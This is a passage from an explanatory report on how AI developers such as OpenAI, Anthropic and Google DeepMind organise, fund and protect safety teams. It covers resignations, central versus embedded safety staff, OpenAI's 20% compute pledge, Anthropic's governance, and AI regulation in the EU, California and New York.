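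That argument depends on objections having some effect. Coxon described colleagues who expected the race to continue whatever they did and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. If colleagues like these never object, or if executives overrule them, the company loses little internal opposition when they leave. Researchers would also put more pressure on a company by leaving together than by leaving one at a time, because one researcher is much easier to replace than fifty. The careers charity 80,000 Hours is more cautious than either side. It recommends only safety and security jobs at Anthropic, and advises people to take a safety job at a frontier company only if they are confident it will do more good than their other options and have tested their reasoning on others.

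### Reading a resignation

Coxon gave up his job and his unvested equity when he resigned, which is good evidence of what he believed but weak evidence about the resources safety work received. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he worried about what might happen as the pressure grew. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. Hubinger stayed, and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Because the two men saw similar dangers at the same company and made opposite choices, neither choice can show whether the safety teams had enough staff or chips.

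Outsiders learn more about resources from a departing employee's statement if it contains something they can check, such as a refused request for chips, a shortened test or an unfilled post. Jan Leike made a checkable complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024, saying that his team had struggled to get compute. Benton has direct experience of a safety team, but his argument about competition is a general claim about incentives, and he gives no figure for what his team lacked.

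Turnover rates would be better evidence than individual cases, because newspapers rarely cover people who leave quietly. If a developer loses 12% of its capability researchers in a year and 25% of a 100-person safety team, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Small teams are harder to judge. If each person has a 12% chance of leaving and they decide independently, a team of ten will lose three or more people about one year in nine through ordinary turnover. To show whether safety staff leave more often, a developer could publish separate figures on resignations, dismissals and internal transfers for safety and capability teams, comparing staff with similar lengths of service.

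## One central safety team or staff spread across groups

A developer can compare turnover in its safety and capability teams only if it knows who belongs to each, which depends on how it organises its staff. It can put safety staff in one team with its own head and budget, or embed them in the research and product teams whose models they check. It can also combine the two, so that safety staff work in those teams but report to a central head of safety.

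| Decision | Central team | Embedded staff | Mixed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires | Head of safety | Research or product manager | Head of safety, with the host team's agreement |
| Who sets priorities | Head of safety | The same manager, alongside the team's other goals | Head of safety sets the main goals and the host team sets daily tasks |
| Who rates performance | Head of safety | The same manager | Head of safety, after hearing from the host manager |
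| Who can stop a launch | Head of safety, if the post carries that power | Whoever is in charge of the launch; safety staff can object | Head of safety, if the post carries that power |

These arrangements are typical, but companies vary. Performance ratings affect pay and promotion, and an embedded tester who asks for two more weeks may be asking the person who rates them to miss a deadline. The mixed form avoids this problem only if the head of safety decides the rating, rather than just signing one written by the host manager.

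Under any of these structures, safety staff can stop a launch only if the company gives them that power. An embedded engineer could have a veto that a central team of 200 people lacks. At OpenAI, the chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision, whichever group the safety staff work in.

### The case for embedding

Supporters of embedding say that safety staff who work next to a model's developers understand the model better and can influence it sooner. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports that Mark Chen used this argument for OpenAI's July 2026 merger of safety and research, and that he didn't want safety to be only a last check before launch. If someone finds a fault while researchers are still choosing training data, the researchers can change the data, but a week before launch they may only have time to add a filter.

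OpenAI had a similar early warning the same month. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a few staff were using a model trained for long tasks when it failed in ways that pre-launch tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions before it let some staff use the model again. People who work with a model every day can notice problems that a separate testing team never thought to look for. But they could also report those problems to a central team, so the example supports early internal use more than embedding safety staff in other groups.

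Embedding may also reduce hostility between groups. In 2024, after the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, the company moved the team's researchers into its wider research organisation. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team might have been a mistake in the first place, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Researchers who meet safety staff only when there is an objection to their work have little reason to volunteer bad news. Critics took the move as a sign that OpenAI wasn't serious about safety. The Information's article defended merging in principle, but said critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

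A central team can also become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", as The Next Web put it. A safety leader who also has authority over research can act directly, while one outside research might have to persuade someone else to stop the work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that in August 2026 Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said researchers couldn't proceed with their training runs until the runs met new safety requirements, however long that took.

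### The case for a central team

A central team gives each safety task a clear owner. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated team to study the limits of its models, run tests and write reports, according to a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. If a test didn't happen, everyone would know whom to ask. When several groups share the work, each can assume that another is covering a risk that falls between them, such as a model that could help someone hack into a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses.

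A company can have named safety teams and still leave responsibilities unclear. OpenAI has had such teams for years, but a former employee told Obsolete that they could never tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

Cuts to safety staff are easier to see when a central team has its own budget. If a central team of 40 loses ten people, its head can show the board that it has shrunk by a quarter. If ten product teams each lose one safety engineer, every manager can call the loss ordinary turnover, and outsiders, who already struggle to count embedded staff, would probably never find out.

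Central teams can also move people to wherever the work is. Suppose a developer has 12 testers and four teams building models, and each model needs 60 person-days of testing. A central team could put all 12 testers on the next launch and finish in five days. If each model team had three testers, the job would take 20 days unless the other teams lent theirs. The embedded testers would already know their model, which would recover some of that time, and the central team would lose its speed advantage if all four models were due at once. Even then, a developer with only one expert on nerve agents would have to share that person among the four teams.

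Critics of OpenAI's merger most often argue that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. But a separate team can also have little influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people there who focused mainly on safety and preparedness were being "increasingly marginalized", even though OpenAI still had a separate Preparedness team at the time.

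### How a warning gets through

A warning helps only if someone notices the problem and the news reaches a person who can act on it. Suppose a safety worker has probability n of noticing a particular fault, and the news then has to pass through k managers, each of whom passes it on with probability p. The chance that it gets through is

n × pᵏ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that embedded staff notice 90% of faults, but their warnings must pass through three product or research managers. A central team notices only 50% because it sees the model later, but its warnings go only through the head of safety. Staff in the mixed form notice 90% and can use both routes. Every manager passes on 80% of warnings in an ordinary month. Just before a launch, the product and research managers pass on only 60%, while the head of safety, who has no release date to meet, still passes on 80%.

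| Structure | Warnings that get through, ordinary month | Just before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Central team | 40% | 40% |
| Embedded staff | 46% | 19% |
| Mixed form | 81% | 76% |

Spreading safety staff across groups works slightly better than a central team in an ordinary month but much worse under deadline pressure. Combining the two works best because, if one manager blocks a warning, staff can still raise it by the other route.

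Two assumptions in the calculation favor the mixed form. The first is that the two routes fail independently, but both would fail if the head of safety and the product managers answered to the same executive and that executive didn't want to hear bad news. The second is that a host team is as open with a colleague who reports elsewhere as with one who reports within the team. If the team became guarded and its safety staff noticed only 60% of faults, the mixed form's result in an ordinary month would fall to 54%.

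### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI has several times moved its work on catastrophic risks between a central team and staff spread across groups. It formed the Preparedness team in 2023. By April 2025 the team's second head had left the role, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, governed all of this work but did not manage the people who ran the tests.

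OpenAI then looked for a new head of preparedness, offering $550,000 a year plus equity. In February 2026 Sam Altman gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic, and said the two of them would make the changes needed "across our entire company", according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'* (2026). OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 still listed the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems as separate posts.

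In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its share listing. The Israeli technology news site CTech quoted Greg Brockman as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

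On 18 August OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the original report and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its story when The Next Web updated its coverage that day.

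In both accounts, the work continues, different senior people are in charge of different risks, and Scandinaro no longer leads the work. He stayed at OpenAI to work on the risks of AI that improves itself. The accounts differ on whether the people who do the work still form a team. If OpenAI's account is right, the company has something close to the mixed form, with specialists reporting to one head of safety. The Financial Times describes something closer to embedding, with the specialists placed in existing teams.

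Both descriptions could fit the same people if they work in different groups and report to Jain. Even then, OpenAI would have lost a leader whose whole job was catastrophic risk. Jain also runs the rest of safety systems, and her superior, Glaese, is also in charge of research. OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by saying whether the specialists share a budget, whether Jain rates their performance, and who judges a model that is risky in more than one area.

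OpenAI continued to make restrictive decisions after the change. In early August it slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* said that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Someone was still doing the assessments that had been the Preparedness team's job. But OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision, and after the Hugging Face attack it might have been cautious under almost any structure. A launch with no recent attack, and with a rival about to release a better model, would be a harder test of the new structure.

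OpenAI had already closed two smaller teams. The AGI Readiness team handled preparations for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI closed it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Other departments absorbed its staff. The Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", and gave its six or seven members other roles, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Achiam had left the company by August.

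Both teams closed when their leaders left or changed jobs, which suggests that a small central team can depend heavily on one person. But because the teams had names, reporters could say when each one ended and what happened to its leader. If OpenAI had spread the same six or seven people across product teams from the beginning, outsiders would almost certainly not have noticed when they moved to other work.

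### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic says that safety is part of all its key teams, but it also has specialised safety teams. Andrea Vallone joined an alignment team under Jan Leike from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, and Mrinank Sharma led a separate safeguards research team until he resigned. In March 2026, Anthropic moved towards centralisation by putting three research units, which it planned to enlarge, into a new Anthropic Institute (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One unit studies Claude's effects on society and another studies its effects on the economy.

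Product leaders at Anthropic have also chosen to restrict access to a model. Anthropic Labs, which develops experimental products, oversees the release of Claude Mythos. One of the unit's first big decisions was to withhold Mythos from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). Anthropic instead gave access to more than 50 organisations so they could strengthen their defences.

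This is the best example of what supporters of embedding hope for, since the people with the most to gain from a launch chose to limit it. But it may not be typical, because Ben Mann, who leads Labs with Mike Krieger, co-founded Anthropic and had previously worked on alignment and preventing harm. A more junior product manager with no safety background might have decided differently, or might not have had the choice.

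Google DeepMind has described a structure close to the mixed form. In an August 2024 summary of its work, the company's AGI Safety and Alignment team said that it did alignment research and tested models for dangerous capabilities. The team was part of a larger safety organisation under Anca Dragan that also included the people who did safety training for the then-current Gemini models, so staff working on a product and staff studying long-term risks had the same head.

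DeepMind also has separate bodies that review risky models. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a warning threshold for a dangerous capability, the company draws up a response plan. Bodies such as the AGI Safety Council then review and approve the plan. This is formally stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, in which the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. But council members can be executives who have their own products to launch, and it's harder to hold one person responsible for a council's decision.

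An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. All three set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards were inadequate. The companies had said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. A commitment to halt is weak if the managers who want to continue also decide whether the conditions for halting have been met.

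### Signs that embedding is working or failing

How embedded safety staff spend their time before a launch is one of the best signs of whether a developer protects safety work from product demands. Suppose eight safety engineers in a product team spend 60% of their hours on safety in an ordinary month, the equivalent of 4.8 full-time people. If that share falls to 20% in the month before a launch because the team needs help fixing bugs, the headcount is still eight, but the developer has the equivalent of only 1.6 full-time people working on safety when it needs the most.

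Promotions are another sign of whether embedding works. If it does, some of the people who found serious faults or argued for a delay should later get good ratings and more responsibility. If they tend to move to other work or leave, their colleagues will learn to object less. A developer would need several years of cases to be confident of the pattern, because few people in any one team will have delayed a launch.

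If embedding safety staff gives earlier warning, a growing share of serious faults should be found during training rather than in the final tests. That share also rises when the final tests get worse at finding faults, so a developer should check it against the number of faults that customers and outside researchers find after release.

The OpenAI Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets staff ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. These requests can help employees check whether anyone is combining results across risk areas. If an employee asks about a risk that involves both biology and hacking and gets two partial answers, nobody is combining the results.

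The most important sign is whether a named person can still refuse a launch. In November, OpenAI wrote that the decisions in its safety reviews "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but it didn't say who makes those decisions. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These documents will do more good if the person who approves them isn't waiting to use the model.

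A developer could publish the job title of the person who can refuse a launch, how often that person has refused one, and how often a superior has overruled them. It should also say who takes over when the post is empty. OpenAI had only an interim head of safety systems in July, and an interim head who wants the permanent job may find it harder to refuse a launch that their superiors want.

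## Making an allocation last

A safety team that gets compute in one round of bargaining can lose it in the next. A ring-fenced allocation is staff, money or compute that managers can't move to other uses without a special decision, so how long it lasts depends on who makes that decision. The table lists the main ways to protect an allocation, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Protection | Who can change it | Who would notice a breach | What a breach costs |
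|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The chief executive | The team that goes short | Trust, and perhaps some staff |
| Published goals | Management | Employees, and outsiders who compare versions | Embarrassment |
| Launch gate | Whoever controls the safety framework | Testers and reviewers | A delayed launch, if the gate holds |
| Board or trust oversight | Directors, trustees or shareholders | Directors, if management shows them the figures | At most, an executive's job |
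| Law | Legislators and regulators | Regulators and whistleblowers | Fines |

The order can vary. For example, a law that only requires a company to publish documents may protect a safety budget less than a launch gate that its executives respect.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then scale up its work with vast amounts of compute. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

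By May 2024 the team no longer existed. Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received that compute. It got far less, through a regular compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

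OpenAI had therefore promised the compute over four years but budgeted it one quarter at a time, so the team would have had to secure its share 16 times. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to argue for it successfully. He lost that influence in November 2023, when he voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that, and another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

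The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said a lack of compute blocked its more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left, and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. Altman accepted that the company had "a lot more to do", according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

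In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the team had received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the passage. A researcher on the team said that most of this compute was on the company's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. If the 1% to 2% is a share of chips, the team's share of computing power was even lower. Researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

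Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, some of whom had left the company unhappy. But two separate investigations reached the same conclusion, and Leike complained publicly under his own name. OpenAI didn't respond when Kahn asked for comment. The team very likely got much less than its members had expected.

### What 20% could have meant

Exactly what OpenAI had promised is less clear. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. News reports added to the confusion. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" and wrote that OpenAI was dedicating a fifth of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which made the promise sound much bigger.

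Suppose a developer has 1 unit of compute in the year it makes the pledge, then 3, 9 and 27 units in the next three years, or 40 in total.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's compute | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 20% |
| A fifth of the first year's compute, every year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2% |
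| A fifth of the first year's compute, spread evenly | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.5% |

Under the most generous reading, the safety team gets 40 times as much compute as under the least generous. On the second reading, the team's share of the company's compute would fall from 20% in the first year to less than 1% in the fourth, even though the company never cut its allocation.

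These invented numbers illustrate how vague the pledge was, but they don't explain what happened to Superalignment. The 2% in the second row is an average over four years of rapid growth, and the team closed after ten months, so the resemblance to The New Yorker's figure is a coincidence. Kahn's sources also said the team never got close to 20% of even the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. The last row would fit a very small first-year share, but nobody has reported that OpenAI had scheduled a large increase for later, and it closed the team with more than three of the four years left.

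OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and said it expected many teams to contribute. It could count alignment work elsewhere in the company towards the 20%, while the reported figures cover only one team. The four-year pledge runs until July 2027. Without a definition or published accounts, outsiders can't calculate how much of the pledge OpenAI has kept.

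### What the broken pledge cost

OpenAI benefited from the pledge at once. Leike told The New Yorker that the new team was "a pretty effective retention tool", because it gave safety researchers a reason to stay. The pledge hurt OpenAI later, when the team's two leaders left and the press reported the shortfall. Researchers who had joined or stayed because of the promise could resign, but they had no way to make OpenAI provide the chips.

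Altman has defended changing course in general. He told The New Yorker that some people want a leader who will pick a view and stick with it, but that AI changes extremely quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This is a fair point about budgets, because a company might learn after a year that its safety researchers need better ideas more than chips, and a fixed share would then waste compute. But a four-year pledge is only useful if it still holds when the person who made it would rather do something else. A company that wants flexibility could make a shorter pledge and keep it.

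A more durable pledge might read: "In every quarter, at least 10% of research compute, measured in H100-equivalent chip-hours, will go to alignment research and dangerous-capability testing. Unused hours carry over for two quarters. The head of safety reports the figure to the board. Only the board can lower the minimum, and it must publish its reasons within 30 days." The 10% is arbitrary. Measuring every quarter prevents the company from postponing most of the compute to a final year. Converting the chips to a common unit stops it from meeting the target with its oldest hardware, provided the conversion reflects how useful the chips are for the research. Because unused hours carry over, a team doesn't have to run pointless experiments late in a quarter to keep its share, and managers gain nothing by delaying approvals until the quarter ends.

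### Anthropic's published goals

Anthropic publishes dated goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Many of the goals need people from departments with different managers, and Anthropic hopes publishing them will act as a "forcing function" that makes those departments cooperate. If a security team asks another department for ten engineers, for example, both managers know the company has publicly set a target date for the work.

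The public version of Anthropic's goals has no figures for the staff, money or compute behind each one, so it protects an allocation only indirectly. Anthropic redacts parts of it to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that elects most of the board can see the full version, so thousands of people inside the company can notice a missed goal. Outsiders can compare the current goals with an archive of old ones.

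One of the goals was to begin "moonshot" security research, including a prototype of how Anthropic's main work would run under extreme security, cut off from outside networks. The first phase was due on 15 May 2026. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September to free resources for another goal, "Leveling up across the board", a long list of more ordinary security improvements. It said that this would do more for safety, and that after early discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years.

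This was a transfer from one security project to another, so it isn't evidence that safety lost resources to products. It may well have been right, since attackers usually look for the weakest point and a long list of small repairs can remove many of them. But the two projects evidently needed some of the same resources, and Anthropic didn't have enough for both. It gave no sign of whether it had considered taking the extra engineers from commercial work. A roadmap that listed staff alongside each goal would have shown whether the total had changed.

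On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of the first phase. It had built prototype environments and tested how much they would slow its staff down, but it hadn't focused on matching physical security controls, "in favor of other work" that it didn't specify. The same day, it added data-centre physical security to the "Leveling up" goal, which is due in July 2027. Part of a project it counted as broadly finished therefore now has a later deadline under a different goal.

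Anthropic also judges whether it has met its own goals. It says it will try not to make them less ambitious just because it can't carry them out, but readers have to decide from its explanations whether it has done so. In October it retired its alignment goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", while it considers which goals are most useful. It had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely running an extra check of its training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Some of these are good reasons to stop, but retiring the goal left the public roadmap with dated goals for security, safeguards and policy and none for alignment. Alignment researchers who want more staff have therefore lost a public deadline they could have cited.

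Changes are much easier to see with the roadmap than with the Superalignment pledge. Anthropic publishes a dated note when it changes a goal, usually with a reason, whereas the public learned about OpenAI's refusals from anonymous employees. But Anthropic has to do little more than write the note to change a goal.

### How a launch gate creates demand for staff

Launch gates protect safety staff in a more practical way, because the company can't release anything until someone does the required work. Besides strengthening the safety team's hand in bargaining, this gives executives who want fast releases their own reason to hire testers. The number of staff needed is roughly

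person-days of required testing per launch ÷ working days between launches.

A company that requires 360 person-days of safety tests before each model launch needs 12 testers to launch every 30 working days and 18 to launch every 20. If executives refuse to hire the extra six, they can launch less often or cut a third of the tests so that 12 testers are enough. Cutting tests costs nothing in the short run, and outsiders would have trouble noticing unless the company published the list of tests.

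Anthropic credits this kind of requirement with getting its ASL-3 protections built. These protections are for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. They include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger security against theft of model weights. Anthropic's policy at the time required them before such a model could be released, so product managers who wanted to sell the model had a reason to help the safety and security teams finish.

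A gate requires finished tests, but a company may not need people to do them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated system for attacking its biological-weapons filters had matched or beaten the best human submission to its bug bounties in all 24 comparisons. The system took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. A gate that used to guarantee work for 12 testers might in future need only three people and a large amount of compute. That could be very good for safety, but it would look like a cut to anyone counting only staff.

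Gates also do little to protect work that they don't require. A team studying how to oversee future models can't point to a launch that depends on its results. If executives hire only as many safety staff as the gates require, they may even move people off this long-term research to get a model through its tests.

Companies usually write the safety requirements they have to meet. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that contained the ASL-3 requirement, as voluntary, and revised it in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new version no longer made that commitment unconditionally. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI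 publicly acknowledged doing so.

A serious argument for this flexibility is that if one careful developer stops and the others don't, customers will move to the others, and less careful developers may end up in the lead. But if the rules are weakened, a safety team that hired people to meet them loses its best argument for keeping those people. A developer could reduce the temptation to rewrite the rules for a particular model by applying any weaker rule only to models whose training starts after the change. It could also require approval for the change from someone who isn't responsible for the release date.

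### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. They can spend heavily on safety without breaching their duty to investors, but they don't have to. Professors who study such companies told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society (La Nación, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

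Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought this legal form was too weak on its own. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form makes directors accountable only to shareholders. The trust has no financial stake in the company and is meant to have five trustees. Anthropic's outside lawyers, who helped design the trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it would gain the power over time to elect a majority of the board.

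Anthropic's trustees can't set a safety budget. They act by electing and removing directors, and can't directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. In TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the trust couldn't remove the chief executive or any other employee. The trust doesn't manage daily operations either, as Financial Express noted. If Dario Amodei cut the alignment team's compute by half, the trustees would first have to find out, then persuade or replace the directors they had elected. Those directors would then have to persuade the rest of the board to overrule him.

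The board can do this, since directors can insist on approving a company's budget, but getting a majority is difficult. The trust directly elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an automated summary of news reports. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus itself, also called one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. In a dispute between the trust and the founders over money for safety, the seventh director could cast the deciding vote.

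The founders have a lot of influence over that director. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, will sit on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The company can put an executive on the committee because the trust's power over the board exempts the company from some of Nasdaq's independence rules. The founders' 50.1% of the shareholder vote comes from a single special share, and each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it. If a simple majority decides, four founders can control the shareholder vote. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety.

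The founders' control could protect safety spending better than the trust does. Ordinary shareholders who thought Anthropic was wasting money on alignment research couldn't outvote the seven founders if they wanted to continue it. But the same control would protect a decision to cut the research if the founders came to believe that staying ahead of rivals mattered more.

The trustees are also limited by the information they receive. Anthropic gives them its full roadmap and the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. In those reports, it assesses the dangers of its models and says whether it should continue to develop and release them. Trustees could read that a risk was low without learning that the team that assessed it had lost a third of its staff. They could better protect an allocation if they also received quarterly figures for safety staff and compute, under fixed definitions.

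Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL reported that its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Published descriptions of the committee don't mention a budget under its control, and as outside directors, the two would depend heavily on management for information.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

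OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over launches, because it can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. OpenAI agreed to this with the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in October 2025. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article posted by a user of the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the committee as having the final say on new models, including Astra.

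Altman still makes the ordinary launch decisions, and the committee can step in before or after a launch if it objects. Because two public officials are parties to the terms, OpenAI's executives can't remove the committee's power simply by editing a policy, which makes it more durable than most launch gates.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models with human feedback, joined the foundation's board and the committee, so the committee has at least one member who knows what alignment research requires. He has said publicly that AI companies, including OpenAI, weren't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could lower it significantly if it tried. Kolter, by contrast, hadn't commented publicly on OpenAI's recent security incidents when 凤凰网 published its article.

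The committee's publicly described powers do not include control of a safety budget. It could still influence one through its power over releases, for example by refusing to clear a model until OpenAI had hired enough people to finish a test. It might also argue that adequate staffing is a safety measure it can require. Either approach works best for testing and safeguards. A committee would find it much harder to delay a profitable model because a long-term research team had received 2% of compute instead of the 20% it had expected.

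A board may also have a power that is too dangerous to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits and full authority to fire Altman. When they fired him, Microsoft, the main investor, and employees with valuable equity pressed them to take him back, and he returned after five days. TIME reported that two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried clients that the same couldn't happen there, but Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed the trust, thought it could.

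A sensible board wouldn't risk a crisis like that over a few percentage points of compute. In an ordinary budget dispute, a smaller power that let directors say no without firing anyone would be more useful. The board could adopt a standing rule requiring a safety committee's approval before management cuts safety's compute below a set minimum or leaves a senior safety post empty for more than 60 days.

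### Legal duties to provide resources

European Union law comes closest to requiring developers to fund safety work. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Under the code, a developer's management body must oversee the resources given to the people responsible for managing these risks. Those resources must include staff, money, computing power and access to information, and be appropriate to the risks of the company's models.

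The code sets no minimum share, so a company could give 2% of its compute to safety and argue that this was appropriate. Like other legal requirements, the duty may not cover research on hypothetical future systems. But a regulator can ask the company how it decided what was enough.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $40 billion could be fined $1.2 billion, enough to make understaffing a poor way to save money. The Commission would probably need to show more than a small budget, because the fine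 would be for breaking the Act itself.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no equivalent duty. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, describe the internal governance that will ensure they do, and report serious safety incidents. The state also protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. This could help someone whose team was too small to control such a danger, but a refused request for chips wouldn't usually be enough by itself.

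New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have created a legal launch gate by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law, and they dropped the ban. The amended act mostly requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

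| | EU code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to provide resources | Yes, "appropriate" to the risks | No | No |
| Main disclosure | Framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office | Public framework and incident reports to the state | Public framework and incident reports to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Through a separate EU directive | Yes, for certain safety staff | No section of its own |
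| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American fines are tiny for companies this size. Anthropic was spending $1 million on compute and infrastructure roughly every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity from a prosecution would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

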